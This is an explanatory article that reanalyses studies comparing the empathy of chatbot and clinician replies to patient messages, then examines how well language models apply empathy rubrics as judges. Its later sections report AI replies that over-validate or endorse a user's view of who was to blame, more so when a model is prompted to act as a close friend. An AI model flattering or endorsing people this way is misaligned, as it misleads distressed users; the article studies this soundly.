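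The rule about real messages kept the questions realistic, but none of the raters in the 15 studies was the patient who had asked. Even in a randomised trial by Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-3.5 helped nurses with live queries at an outpatient reception desk, laypeople and health professionals scored the transcripts afterwards. Howcroft and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate in nine studies and serious in six.

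They could pool 13 of the 15 comparisons, but their article is inconsistent about which ones. They write that they could not pool a study of laboratory results and that they left out a dermatology study, yet both appear among the pooled effects. The two actually missing are the cancer study by Chen and colleagues, whose chatbots all answered the same questions, and a second dermatology study that lacked usable numbers. Combining the 13 printed effects by the standard method reproduces the pooled result of 0.87 (0.54 to 1.20), so the mistake seems to be only in the wording.

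### Turning 0.87 into "73%" and "two points"

Few readers have a feel for an SMD, so Howcroft and colleagues translate it twice. They first say that ChatGPT has a 73% likelihood of seeming more empathic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head matchup. This is the probability of superiority, and it follows from the SMD if both sets of scores form bell curves of equal width:

probability of superiority = Φ(SMD / √2)

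Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The formula divides by √2 because the difference between two random scores varies √2 times as much as a single score. Dividing 0.87 by 1.414 gives 0.615, and 73% of the curve lies below that point.

The calculation is correct, but "head-to-head" is misleading because the formula compares a random chatbot score with a random human score, and the two may come from different questions and different raters. The result does not mean that 73% of patients would find the chatbot's answer to their own question more empathetic.

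Howick (2025), a co-author of the review, tells general readers in *AI is beating doctors at empathy* that AI replies were rated as more empathic "87% of the time". That figure represents 13 of the 15 studies, not a share of replies, and is unrelated to the SMD of 0.87.

The second translation puts the difference at roughly two points on a ten-point scale. Converting an SMD to points means multiplying it by a standard deviation, so this figure assumes a standard deviation of about 2.3 points (2 / 0.87). That is a reasonable guess, since CARE scores in the Italian multiple sclerosis study had a standard deviation of about 9 on a 40-point span, equivalent to 2.25 on a ten-point span.

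The gaps in individual studies were often far from two points. When scores are rescaled to a ten-point range, ChatGPT's lead was about a third of a point in the Italian study and 3.75 points on AskDocs.

### How far apart the studies are

Study results vary partly by chance because each study has a limited number of replies and raters. Heterogeneity is the variation beyond that. To measure it, a meta-analyst divides each study's squared distance from the average by the square of that study's standard error, then adds up the results to get Q. If the 13 studies differed only by chance, Q would be about 12, one less than the number of studies, but the printed effects give a Q of about 386.

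I² is the share of Q that chance doesn't account for:

I² = (Q − 12) / Q = (386 − 12) / 386 = 97%

Nearly all the disagreement between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Grouping the studies by model barely reduces it, since I² is 99% among the four GPT-3.5 studies and 87% among the nine GPT-4 studies. The GPT-4 studies had a higher average (1.03 against 0.51), but the difference was not significant.

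Tau² is a better guide than I² to how large the disagreement is in practical terms. It estimates the variance of the true effects from one study to another. I² also depends on the size of the studies, so if every study had thousands of raters, even trivial differences would produce an I² near 100%. For the nine GPT-4 studies, tau² is 0.19, so the true effects have a standard deviation of √0.19, or 0.44.

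With tau² we can estimate what a tenth study of the same general kind would find. The range is called a prediction interval:

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(tau² + SE²)

The average is 1.03. Dividing the width of its confidence interval, 1.35 − 0.71, by 3.92 gives a standard error (SE) of 0.163. Adding the squared SE, 0.027, to the between-study variance, 0.19, and taking the square root gives 0.465. For nine studies the usual multiplier *t* is 2.36, so the prediction interval extends 1.10 on either side of the average, from −0.07 to 2.13.

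The published confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.35 shows how precise the average effect from the nine studies is. The prediction interval is much wider because it describes the true effect in one new setting, which could be anywhere from no difference to a very large one. For all 13 studies, it runs from about −0.4 to 2.2. Expressed as a probability of superiority, that range is 38% to 94%, which includes the well-known 73%.

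Even this range is rough, since it assumes that the next study resembles a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, and 13 studies give only an approximate value for tau². But it is a better summary for a hospital deciding whether the result would hold for its own doctors and patients. Howcroft and colleagues conclude that text-based chatbots are "unlikely to cause harm through deficits in empathy". That is too confident given this range, and, as Howick points out, none of the studies measured harm.

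When studies disagree this much, the method also gives them nearly equal weight. The Italian study, with 1,133 patients, gets about 9% of the weight. The one pooled study that favoured doctors gets about 7%, although its wide confidence interval suggests it had only around 30 ratings on each side. Without that study, the average would rise from 0.87 to about 1.0.

### What the studies asked and whom they asked

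The table lists the pooled studies by the size of the chatbot's lead, then the two that could not be pooled. A negative SMD favours the professionals. "One item" means a single question on a numbered scale.

| Subject of the messages | Human writers | Instrument | Raters | SMD (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | One item, 1–10 | Laypeople and professionals | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) |
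| General health, AskDocs | Volunteer physicians | One item, 1–5 | Clinicians | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) |
| General health, web platform | Expert panel | One item, 1–5 | Patients and physicians | 1.44 (1.13 to 1.76) |
| Laboratory results, Reddit | Physicians | One item, 1–6 | Professionals | 1.44 (1.12 to 1.75) |
| Thyroid disease | Surgeons | One item, 1–5 | Patients and surgeons | 1.42 (0.85 to 1.99) |
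| Mental health, Reddit | Licensed therapists | One item, 1–5 | A psychology student and an intern | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) |
| Breast reconstruction | Surgeons and other clinicians | One item, 1–5 | Medical students | 0.83 (−0.09 to 1.75) |
| Autism | Physicians on a paid website | One item, 1–5 | Physicians | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.99) |
| Outpatient reception | Nurses | One item, 1–5 | Laypeople and professionals | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) |
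| Messages to primary care | The patients' own clinics | Box ticked for "empathetic" | Physicians | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) |
| Lupus | Rheumatologists | One item, 0–10 | Patients and rheumatologists | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) |
| Multiple sclerosis | Five neurologists together | CARE, ten items | Patients | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
| Dermatology messages | The patients' own dermatologists | One item, 1–5 | Physicians and laypeople | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) |
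| Cancer, AskDocs | Physicians | Items for emotional and cognitive empathy, 1–5 | Cancer specialists | Not pooled |
| Dermatology chats | Dermatologists | Count of empathic phrases | Researchers | Not pooled |

The single items measured different qualities. Raters judged how "empathetic or friendly" the web platform replies were. For thyroid disease they judged compassion, for the reception desk consideration of the patient's perspective, and for autism a mixture of respect, communication, compassion and emotional connection. A cheerful reply that misunderstood the patient could score well on the web platform item and badly on the reception desk item. Converting the ratings to SMDs puts them in the same units but doesn't remove these differences.

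Only three of the 15 studies reported any test of reliability. Only the Italian study, by Maida and colleagues, had raters use validated tools, although Howick writes in the popular article that the raters used "validated assessment tools".

### Why one study can't settle whether the instrument matters

The study with the validated instrument found an SMD of 0.15, while the best-known study with a single item found 1.91. The chatbot's advantage may be much smaller when measured with a validated questionnaire, but comparing these two studies can't establish this.

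The instrument could have this effect, since some CARE items hardly apply to a short text, and guesses would blur any real difference between two answers. But the studies also differed in nearly every other way. In the Italian study, neurologists worked together on the human answers and patients with the disease rated them, whereas the AskDocs answers came from forum volunteers and were rated by the paper's own coauthors. The AskDocs SMD is also made larger by using the spread of three-rater averages, which is narrower than the spread of individual patients' scores used in the Italian SMD.

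Results in the Italian study varied widely by question, even though the instrument, raters and writers stayed the same. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, ChatGPT's SMD was 0.61 for the question about tiredness in summer, 0.04 for a new lesion on a brain scan, 0.09 for tiredness on long walks and −0.14 for an antibiotic. If Maida and colleagues had used only the first question, their CARE result would have been close to those of the middling single-item studies.

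Four questions are also too few to support the narrow interval of 0.07 to 0.23, which accounts for chance variation in which patients took part but not in which questions they saw. Treating the four questions as a sample of those patients might ask widens the interval to about −0.4 to 0.7. Patients chose ChatGPT's answer 51% of the time overall, preferring it on two questions and the neurologists' answer on the other two.

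To find out what the instrument contributes, researchers would need to have the same people rate the same replies on both CARE and a single item, or randomly assign raters to one or the other. None of the 15 studies did this.

### A second pooled estimate

*Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, the 2026 review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), seems to confirm the result. It included ten studies from a search up to March 2025. Pooling four of them gave an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60), with an I² of 73%.

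This is weak confirmation because three of the four studies were already in the earlier meta-analysis, which covered the web platform, multiple sclerosis and autism. The new one, by Yan and colleagues (2025), compared ChatGPT with gastroenterologists answering questions about inflammatory bowel disease and found no significant difference (3.98 against 3.95 out of 5).

The figure of 1.02 is also hard to reproduce. Howcroft and colleagues report SMDs of 1.44, 0.15 and 0.80 for the three shared studies, an average of 0.80. Adding a fourth study with an effect near zero should lower the average to about 0.6, and giving more weight to the largest study would lower it further. The JMIR review must have calculated at least one of the effects differently. The review also reports the forum study's 9.8 as an odds ratio, although the odds ratio from the same counts is about 17.

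The reviewers suggest that the gastroenterologists may have written fairly empathetic replies, leaving ChatGPT less room to do better. When the material came from multi-turn consultations, raters judged ChatGPT's replies less empathetic than the physicians'.

### Doctors on a paid website

If the quality of the human replies matters this much, the chatbot's lead should shrink when doctors have more reason to make an effort. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 239 questions about autism from a Chinese website where people pay for medical advice. Three senior physicians rated the doctors' original answers alongside new ones from GPT-4 and ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu.

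GPT-4 averaged 3.64 for empathy, the physicians 3.13 and ERNIE Bot 3.11, so GPT-4's advantage doesn't extend to chatbots in general. The physicians received one of the top two ratings 44% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4. These physicians did much better than those on AskDocs, where only 5% of physicians' replies reached that level on average. But the raters preferred the physicians' answers overall, choosing them in 47% of evaluations and GPT-4's in 35%, and found them more useful.

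The true gap is probably smaller than the pooled SMD of 0.80. The confidence intervals that He and colleagues published imply a standard deviation of about 1.06 for individual ratings, so their gap of 0.51 points would be an SMD of 0.48. Treating those intervals as if they came from 239 ratings instead of 717 gives a value near 0.8. Correcting this would lower the GPT-4 average by only about 0.04.

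Differences between the human writers can't explain the whole spread, though. The three pooled studies that used Reddit have an average SMD of 1.44. But surgeons answering thyroid patients did about as badly, and patient relations officers, whose job is to placate people, did worst.

### Clinicians answering their own patients

A family doctor may remember something that a stranger on a forum can't learn from the patient's message, such as that the patient's husband died in March. According to Howcroft and colleagues, clinicians were answering their own patients, with access to their records, in only two of the 15 studies. Those two studies had opposite results.

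*Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) used messages sent to internal medicine clinics at a New York health system. GPT-4 had drafted answers in the background from prompts that included details such as recent test results or current medication. Sixteen primary care physicians read these drafts and the clinics' real replies without knowing which was which. They said whether each would be a better starting point than a blank page and, if so, why.

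The physicians ticked "empathetic" as a reason for 32 of the 86 usable GPT-4 drafts (37%) and 13 of the 79 usable human replies (16%). Howcroft and colleagues appear to have treated these percentages as averages, which gives their SMD of 0.48. The usual conversion from an odds ratio would give 0.61. Both figures cover only replies that a physician had already accepted as usable, most of which were not ticked as empathetic.

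The physicians hardly agreed with one another on communication style, where the reliability of a single rater was 0.09. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 40 such raters would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.8. Small and colleagues don't report the reliability for the empathy box, but there is little reason to expect it to be much higher.

They were surprised that the clinics' staff had not used their knowledge of the patients to write more empathetically than GPT-4. The way they chose the messages may partly explain this. They dropped 199 of the 576 they reviewed because a rater would have needed outside information, such as a test result or the name of a drug, to judge the reply. Knowing the patient must have mattered in many of these exchanges. The raters also had no way to recognise any reference to something personal from an earlier visit.

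Still, some of the human replies were poor. Among replies that scored badly on style, the physicians objected to the tone of 45% of the human ones and 11% of GPT-4's, and a few comments described human replies as unresponsive or rude. They criticised GPT-4 more often for wordiness, and some comments called it insensitive to the urgency of a problem. An onlooker can notice a warm tone without knowing the patient, and the replies the physicians ticked as empathetic had about twice the proportion of emotion words that the others had. About four in five of those words were positive.

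In the other study, Reynolds, Nadelman and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 with dermatologists answering patients through the electronic medical record. Physician raters found the dermatologists significantly more empathetic. Non-physician raters also rated the dermatologists higher, but the difference was not significant. The study's SMD of −0.99 is the only negative one in the meta-analysis.

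We don't know whether a continuing relationship makes a doctor's written replies seem more empathetic to a reader, let alone to the patient. The dermatologists knew their patients and were rated more empathetic than the model, but the clinic staff in New York also knew their patients and were rated less empathetic. The two studies also differ in the model, the specialty, the wording of the question and the kind of staff who replied, and the dermatology study was small.

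The remaining dermatology study also favoured the doctors overall. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI in health*, had people chat about a skin problem with either a clinician or Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google. Coders then counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion in the transcripts. The dermatologists used more of these in total, but the model used more expressions of compassion, so a measure that equated empathy with compassion would have favoured the model. Li and colleagues had not told the model to use empathic language, and counting phrases can't show whether a phrase suited the moment.

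In practice, many patients will receive replies that a model drafts and a physician edits. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which physicians could use GPT-4 drafts when answering real messages. Some thought the drafts added empathy, while others found the tone overly nice. In the examples, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, so an empathy rating of such a message might mostly reflect the model's text.

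### Patients and oncologists reading the same replies

A larger study, published after Howcroft and colleagues finished their search, also used clinicians' real messages and shows how much the choice of rater can matter. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 records of written consultations from 17 oncologists in China, with new and existing patients, and had GPT-4 answer the same patients. Three oncologists and a panel of 20 people with cancer then rated both sets of replies for empathy from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without labels showing who wrote them.

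The researchers separated requests for explanation, such as what a scan meant, from requests for help with a treatment decision. The averages and SMDs below come from the published counts of each rating.

| Messages | Raters | Physicians | GPT-4 | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (2,364) | Oncologists | 2.48 | 4.01 | 1.89 |
| Explanation (2,364) | Patients | 3.70 | 3.64 | −0.06 |
| Treatment decision (1,893) | Oncologists | 3.13 | 3.43 | 0.33 |
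| Treatment decision (1,893) | Patients | 3.94 | 2.56 | −1.46 |

For explanations, the oncologists gave GPT-4 almost exactly the same lead that clinicians had given ChatGPT on AskDocs. The patients rated the same replies almost equally, with a median rating of 4 for both GPT-4 and the physicians. The physicians had a slight edge that was just significant (*p* = 0.04). The patients rated more of the physicians' replies excellent (27% against 16%), but also more of them poor or fair (16% against 8%).

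Most of the disagreement was about the physicians. The oncologists rated 46% of their colleagues' explanations poor or fair. Perhaps they had been taught to look for explicit statements of sympathy, while patients were satisfied with a direct answer, but the study did not test this. The disagreement suggests caution about the four pooled studies that used only health professionals as raters.

On treatment decisions, the oncologists gave the physicians and GPT-4 the same median of 3 but slightly favoured GPT-4. The patients favoured the physicians, giving them a median of 4 and GPT-4 a median of 2.

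The patients' empathy ratings may also reflect other qualities of the replies. They rated 93% of the physicians' replies about treatment as at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 51% of GPT-4's, and also found the physicians' replies more complete. These impressions could have raised the physicians' empathy scores through a halo effect. Alternatively, someone deciding about chemotherapy may feel poorly understood by a kind reply that doesn't help them decide, in which case GPT-4's low empathy score is accurate.

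GPT-4 was also at a disadvantage because Bai and colleagues gave it the patient's messages in order, but without the physician's. If a doctor asked how long the pain had lasted and the patient typed "about two weeks", GPT-4 received only the answer. Its replies could easily seem inattentive as a result.

The number of ratings also raises doubts. In a two-month study, two of the oncologists each had to assess all 8,514 replies, and each patient had to assess about 850. Raters with that many replies to assess would not read each one as carefully as someone waiting for an answer.

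Other studies that used both kinds of rater don't show such a sharp split. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the source of the web platform result, patients rated ChatGPT 1.48 points above the expert panel and physicians rated it 1.42 points above. Thyroid patients and surgeons both favoured GPT-4. In the lupus study by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), patients' ratings favoured GPT-4 by 1.32 points out of 10 in English but by a non-significant 0.18 in Chinese. Rheumatologists' ratings gave GPT-4 a significant lead only in Chinese.

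The patients in all these studies were proxies, reading answers to somebody else's question.

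## Experts, crowd workers and models applying the same empathy rubrics

In the study by Bai and colleagues, oncologists and people with cancer gave very different empathy scores to the same messages from physicians. Each rater answered one question with one number, so nobody can tell what the two groups disagreed about. When raters score each component of a rubric separately, researchers can see whether they disagree about the sympathy, understanding or questions in a reply. If raters keep interpreting a component differently, researchers can rewrite it.

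Applying a rubric takes time, and raters usually need training, so researchers have begun to use language models instead of people to apply rubrics. They defend these LLM judges mainly by showing that the models' scores match those of human experts.

### Scoring one reply with EPITOME

Sharma and colleagues designed EPITOME, the rubric in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, for replies between strangers on mental health forums. They worked with clinical psychologists to adapt scales from face-to-face therapy for use on short written messages. The levels are absent (0 points), weak (1) and strong (2). The examples below all reply to someone who wrote "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

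| Component | Weak (1 point) | Strong (2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern | Hints at the feeling: "Everything will be fine" | Names the feeling: "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: understanding of the person's feelings and experiences | Claims to understand: "I understand how you feel" | Names the inferred feeling ("This must be terrifying") or describes a similar experience |
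| Explorations: interest in feelings and experiences the person hasn't mentioned | Generic question: "What happened?" | Specific question: "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that contains only advice, facts or abuse scores 0 on everything.

In one exchange in the paper, someone who was happy an hour ago and is now sad wonders whether they are going mad. The original reply, "Try mindful meditation which can control anxiety", only gives advice and scores 0 out of 6. A participant in a small trial rewrote it with feedback from a program trained on EPITOME scores. In the new version, the participant says they have struggled with the same thing and that "it really pains me to hear" about it, then asks, "Have you considered trying meditation?"

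Emotional reactions get 2 points because the writer names a feeling. Interpretations also get 2 because mentioning a similar experience counts as strong, although a strict rater might give 1 for a description this vague. The question is harder to score because it asks about a remedy, while the definition requires an interest in what the person feels or has been through. Explorations should therefore get 0, for a total of 4. Sharma and colleagues count the question as an improvement in exploration, even though they list questions that don't explore feelings as one cause of their program's mistakes.

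Component scores can also differ in how they relate to recipients' reactions. Sharma and colleagues trained their program on 10,143 human-scored replies and ran it on 235,000 exchanges from TalkLife, a peer support network. People who had asked for help gave 45% more likes to strongly empathetic replies than to replies without empathy. Replies with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes than those with none but 47% more answers, presumably because people answer a question instead of liking it. The study was observational, so people may have been reacting to something else about the replies. But it examined recipients' own behaviour, which few studies of empathy ratings do.

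### Twenty-one questions about 200 conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues compared experts, crowd workers and models in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (posted in 2025, published in February 2026). They took 50 text conversations from each of four datasets and applied each dataset's own framework.

| Framework | Conversations | Questions and scale | Crowd workers per conversation |
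|---|---|---|---|
| EmpatheticDialogues | Short chats about negative emotions | 3, from 1 to 5 | 2 |
| EPITOME | Reddit posts about mental health, with one reply each | 3, from 0 to 2 | 1, with up to an hour's training |
| Perceived Empathy | Written replies to the personal stories collected by Yin and colleagues | 9, from 1 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| Lend an Ear | Four-minute chats with a simulated partner about trouble at work | 6, from 1 to 5 | 2 to 11 |

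People wrote all the supportive replies. Three co-authors served as the experts: two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. The four frameworks have 21 questions between them, so each expert gave 1,050 scores, and the three gave 3,150 together. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet together gave another 3,150. The team also had 2,844 scores from crowd workers, including those already published with three of the datasets.

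To measure agreement, Kumar and colleagues used quadratically weighted kappa:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between two raters' scores for the same reply) / (average squared gap when their scores are paired at random)

Squaring the gap makes a two-point disagreement count four times as much as a one-point one. In the next table, the first results column shows the median for the three pairs of experts. The other two columns compare Gemini's scores and the crowd's average score with the experts' median score.

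| Component | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EmpatheticDialogues** | | | |
| Empathy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Fluency | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| **EPITOME** | | | |
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| **Perceived Empathy** | | | |
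| Understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Validated | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Affirmed | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Accepted | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Cared for | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Seen | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Effort by the writer | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| **Lend an Ear** | | | |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
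| Demonstrating understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Shifting focus to oneself | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most on what they could point to in the text, such as advice, questions and a supporter's talk about themselves. They agreed much less on whether a reply showed understanding, because a rater has to work out what the distressed person feels and then whether the supporter has grasped it. Effort is an exception because experts agreed on it even though it isn't visible in a transcript either, but they may have judged it by length. The low kappa for fluency could mean that nearly all the replies were easy to read, since small disagreements lower kappa sharply when scores hardly vary.

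Even when a rubric divides empathy into components, raters may not treat them as separate. For each component, Kumar and colleagues calculated a variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in an expert's scores that the other components predict. The factor was above 10 for all three EmpatheticDialogues questions and for eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions, which corresponds to an *R*² above 0.9. The experts evidently barely distinguished between a reply that would make someone feel seen and one that would make them feel accepted. A halo effect or near-synonymous questions could produce this pattern.

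### When raters use different definitions

Crowd workers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 components and agreed poorly with them, with a median kappa of 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but 0.33 is the median of the published values.) Some of the crowd workers' scores are hard to defend. In one Lend an Ear chat, the experts considered the supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the other three variously took it as validation, encouragement to say more and a demonstration of understanding.

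A second example is less clear. A Reddit user was lonely, and the reply included "Being alone is difficult" and "I reconnected with an old friend". The experts rated this a weak interpretation because of the first phrase. The crowd worker rated it strong because of the second, which Kumar and colleagues reject as not directly about feelings. But Sharma and colleagues had trained their workers to count a similar experience as a strong interpretation, so the worker had good reason for the score. The experts had only a one-line question and a brief overview.

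The training also seems to have led the workers to rate interpretations almost always as either strong or absent. In the full set of 3,081 Reddit replies, they rated 1,321 as having strong interpretations, 115 as having weak ones and the rest as having none. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, the workers found strong interpretations in half the conversations, while the experts found them in a fifth. Much of the disagreement about interpretations may therefore come from the two groups using different definitions rather than from the workers' lack of skill. The frameworks also conflict, since talking about one's own experience raises the score in EPITOME and can lower it in Lend an Ear.

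Shared training can make interpretations easier to score consistently. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), the human raters were students, mostly psychology majors, trained on the study's own coding scheme. Three of them and a model scored 50 therapy utterances. Agreement between the model and the students (intraclass correlation) was highest for interpretations (0.75) and lowest for emotional reactions (0.60). Communication researchers normally train their coders together until they agree well enough. Kumar and colleagues skipped that step and accept that their experts' agreement is a conservative estimate of what experts could achieve.

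### Expert agreement as a benchmark

Researchers often test an automated judge by treating the experts' median score as the right answer and counting how often the judge gives it. With three experts, the median is also the majority's score whenever two of them agree. Kumar and colleagues object that no single right answer exists when careful experts disagree, so they check whether a model agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another. A kappa of 0.5 would be poor for explorations, where experts reach 0.76, but good for interpretations, where they reach 0.29. When experts can't agree on a question, researchers should revise it before concluding that the model is at fault.

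Accuracy, the share of exact matches, can also overstate or understate how well a judge agrees with experts. Suppose the experts find no dismissal in 45 of 50 chats. A judge that answers "not at all" every time has 90% accuracy but a quadratically weighted kappa of 0. In another set of 50 replies, the experts give each score from 1 to 5 to ten replies. A judge that scores every reply one point higher, except for the 5s, which it marks as 4s, has 0% accuracy but a weighted kappa of 0.71.

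The same problem appears in the study's F1 scores, which are similar to accuracy but balance false alarms against misses. The experts' F1 averaged 63.9 on EPITOME and 32.0 on Perceived Empathy, although their average kappa was lower on EPITOME (0.46 against 0.60). Exact matches are easier with EPITOME's three possible scores than with Perceived Empathy's seven. Researchers can also turn a seven-point scale into a yes-or-no label, but F1 then depends heavily on the cut-off. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowd on whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 was 16.4 on the full scale and ranged from 45 to 94.7 with two categories.

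### How close the models came

Gemini's median agreement with the experts was 0.60, and the experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. Gemini's ratings agreed with the experts' ratings better than the crowd's did on 18 of the 21 components. Gemini usually agreed well with the experts on components where the experts agreed well with one another. The two sets of kappas correlated at 0.67 across the components, compared with 0.17 for the experts and the crowd. Matthew Groh, the study's senior author, said in Kellogg Insight's *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that "LLMs as a judge are only as reliable as the framework is."

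Gemini was close to expert reliability but probably a little below it. Its score of 0.60 measures agreement with the median of three experts, whereas the experts' 0.58 measures agreement between individual experts, whose ratings are noisier than the median. If scores follow a bell curve, a fourth expert as consistent as the first three would agree with that median at about 0.66. Each component also had only 50 conversations, so individual kappas could easily be off by 0.15.

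Agreement with the experts varied more between models than the headline result suggests. In the supplement, when the prompt included a few scored examples, median agreement across the 21 components was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o, all above the crowd's 0.33. Gemini's figures in the supplement also differ from those in the main results. For unsolicited advice, its agreement is 0.47 in the supplement but 0.66 in the main results.

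The models also had more help than the crowd workers. Their prompt contained three examples scored by the experts and several pages of guidance on empathic listening, such as to validate feelings before solving problems and ask permission before giving advice. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but Gemini's lead over the crowd workers partly reflects better instructions.

A fairer comparison would leave out one human rater at a time and measure how well that person and the model each agree with the rest. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) describes a leave-one-rater-out analysis with four outside raters and 13 simulated patients who had taken part in the conversations. The researchers also used the simulated patients' ratings to help choose GPT-5.4 from several candidate judges. Testing the judge on ratings that helped select it is likely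 to make its agreement look better than it would be with new raters.

### What experts and models could both miss

An LLM judge that reproduces the experts' scores also reproduces any faults in them. Two of the three experts came from the same teaching tradition, and the models' prompt contained similar rules about listening before advising. High agreement shows that a model can apply these rules, but not that a reply which follows them makes the other person feel understood.

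The Perceived Empathy dataset allows a partial check because the recipients rated the replies themselves. On the six questions that both groups answered, the median kappa with the recipients was 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts, so a model that copied the experts perfectly would also score 0.11.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients' and crowd workers' scores are similar mainly because both groups are generous. Recipients mostly gave scores of 5, 6 or 7, perhaps out of politeness. This explanation is reasonable, since kappa falls when one rater is consistently stricter. If each rater's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 and an expert scored every reply exactly two points lower than the recipients did, kappa would be only about 0.42. A correlation would ignore this constant gap and show whether experts and recipients ranked the replies similarly.

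The models' clearest failure was on dismissed emotions. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.49, while Gemini reached 0.17 and no model exceeded 0.14 in the supplement. Dismissal was probably rare in these chats, which makes a high kappa harder to achieve, but the experts scored the same chats and still agreed more. For anyone who wants an LLM judge to catch harmful replies, this poor result matters more than the reassuring median.

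Other faults can't lower a score because none of the frameworks includes them. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), Groh warns about over-validation and gives the example "You did everything right, this had nothing to do with you". That sentence would probably score well on validation, and none of the 21 questions covers whether such reassurance is true or wise. Experts and models could therefore agree perfectly on its scores without identifying the problem.

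In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) introduce a rubric that separates soothing a person and reframing the situation from endorsing the person's view of what happened and who was to blame. If someone believes a friend meant to hurt them, a reply can comfort them without confirming that belief. Two raters from a professional counselling programme scored 60 GPT-5.6 replies to Reddit posts, as did two newer models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5.

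| Agreement (weighted kappa) | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen with Claude | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Lay raters' average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On endorsement, the models agreed with the experts' average more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models did better than the experts, because averaging removed some of the experts' individual variation. Averaging explains only part of the gap, since a third expert of similar quality would agree with the average at about 0.47, compared with 0.40 between the experts. The rest could be chance, because the confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

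People without clinical training often missed endorsement even when the rubric included it. In the 30 cases where both experts found a form of endorsement, a majority of lay raters found it in 18. Lay raters also rated replies in the style of a friend and replies in the style of a therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. In a larger set of 8,930 replies scored by the two models, telling GPT-5.6 to act as a close friend increased endorsement, while telling it to act as a therapist reduced it. A developer who relied on overall helpfulness ratings would have little warning of this difference.

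Qwen's and Claude's ratings agreed more closely with each other than with the experts' ratings on every component. The models may be more consistent than people, but they may also share a way of interpreting replies that differs from the experts'. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may have the same blind spots as another model whose text it scores. Kumar and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens, because people wrote all the replies scored in their study.

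### Models checking a model's scores

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can establish trust in a rubric without a human standard. They think people agree too little about emotional support to provide one, with correlations between raters levelling off at about 0.45. Their rubric has nine dimensions, including restraint in giving advice, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the scoring.

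One check used 50 conversations between various models and a simulated user. Four other models gave each conversation a single empathy score from 1 to 10, without seeing the rubric. The average of these scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.748 with the rubric's average, so the two ranked the conversations similarly. The individual models' correlations ranged from 0.474 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.726 for Claude Opus 4.7, which comes from the same company as the judge. GPT-5.4 Pro returned usable scores for only 27 of the 50 conversations.

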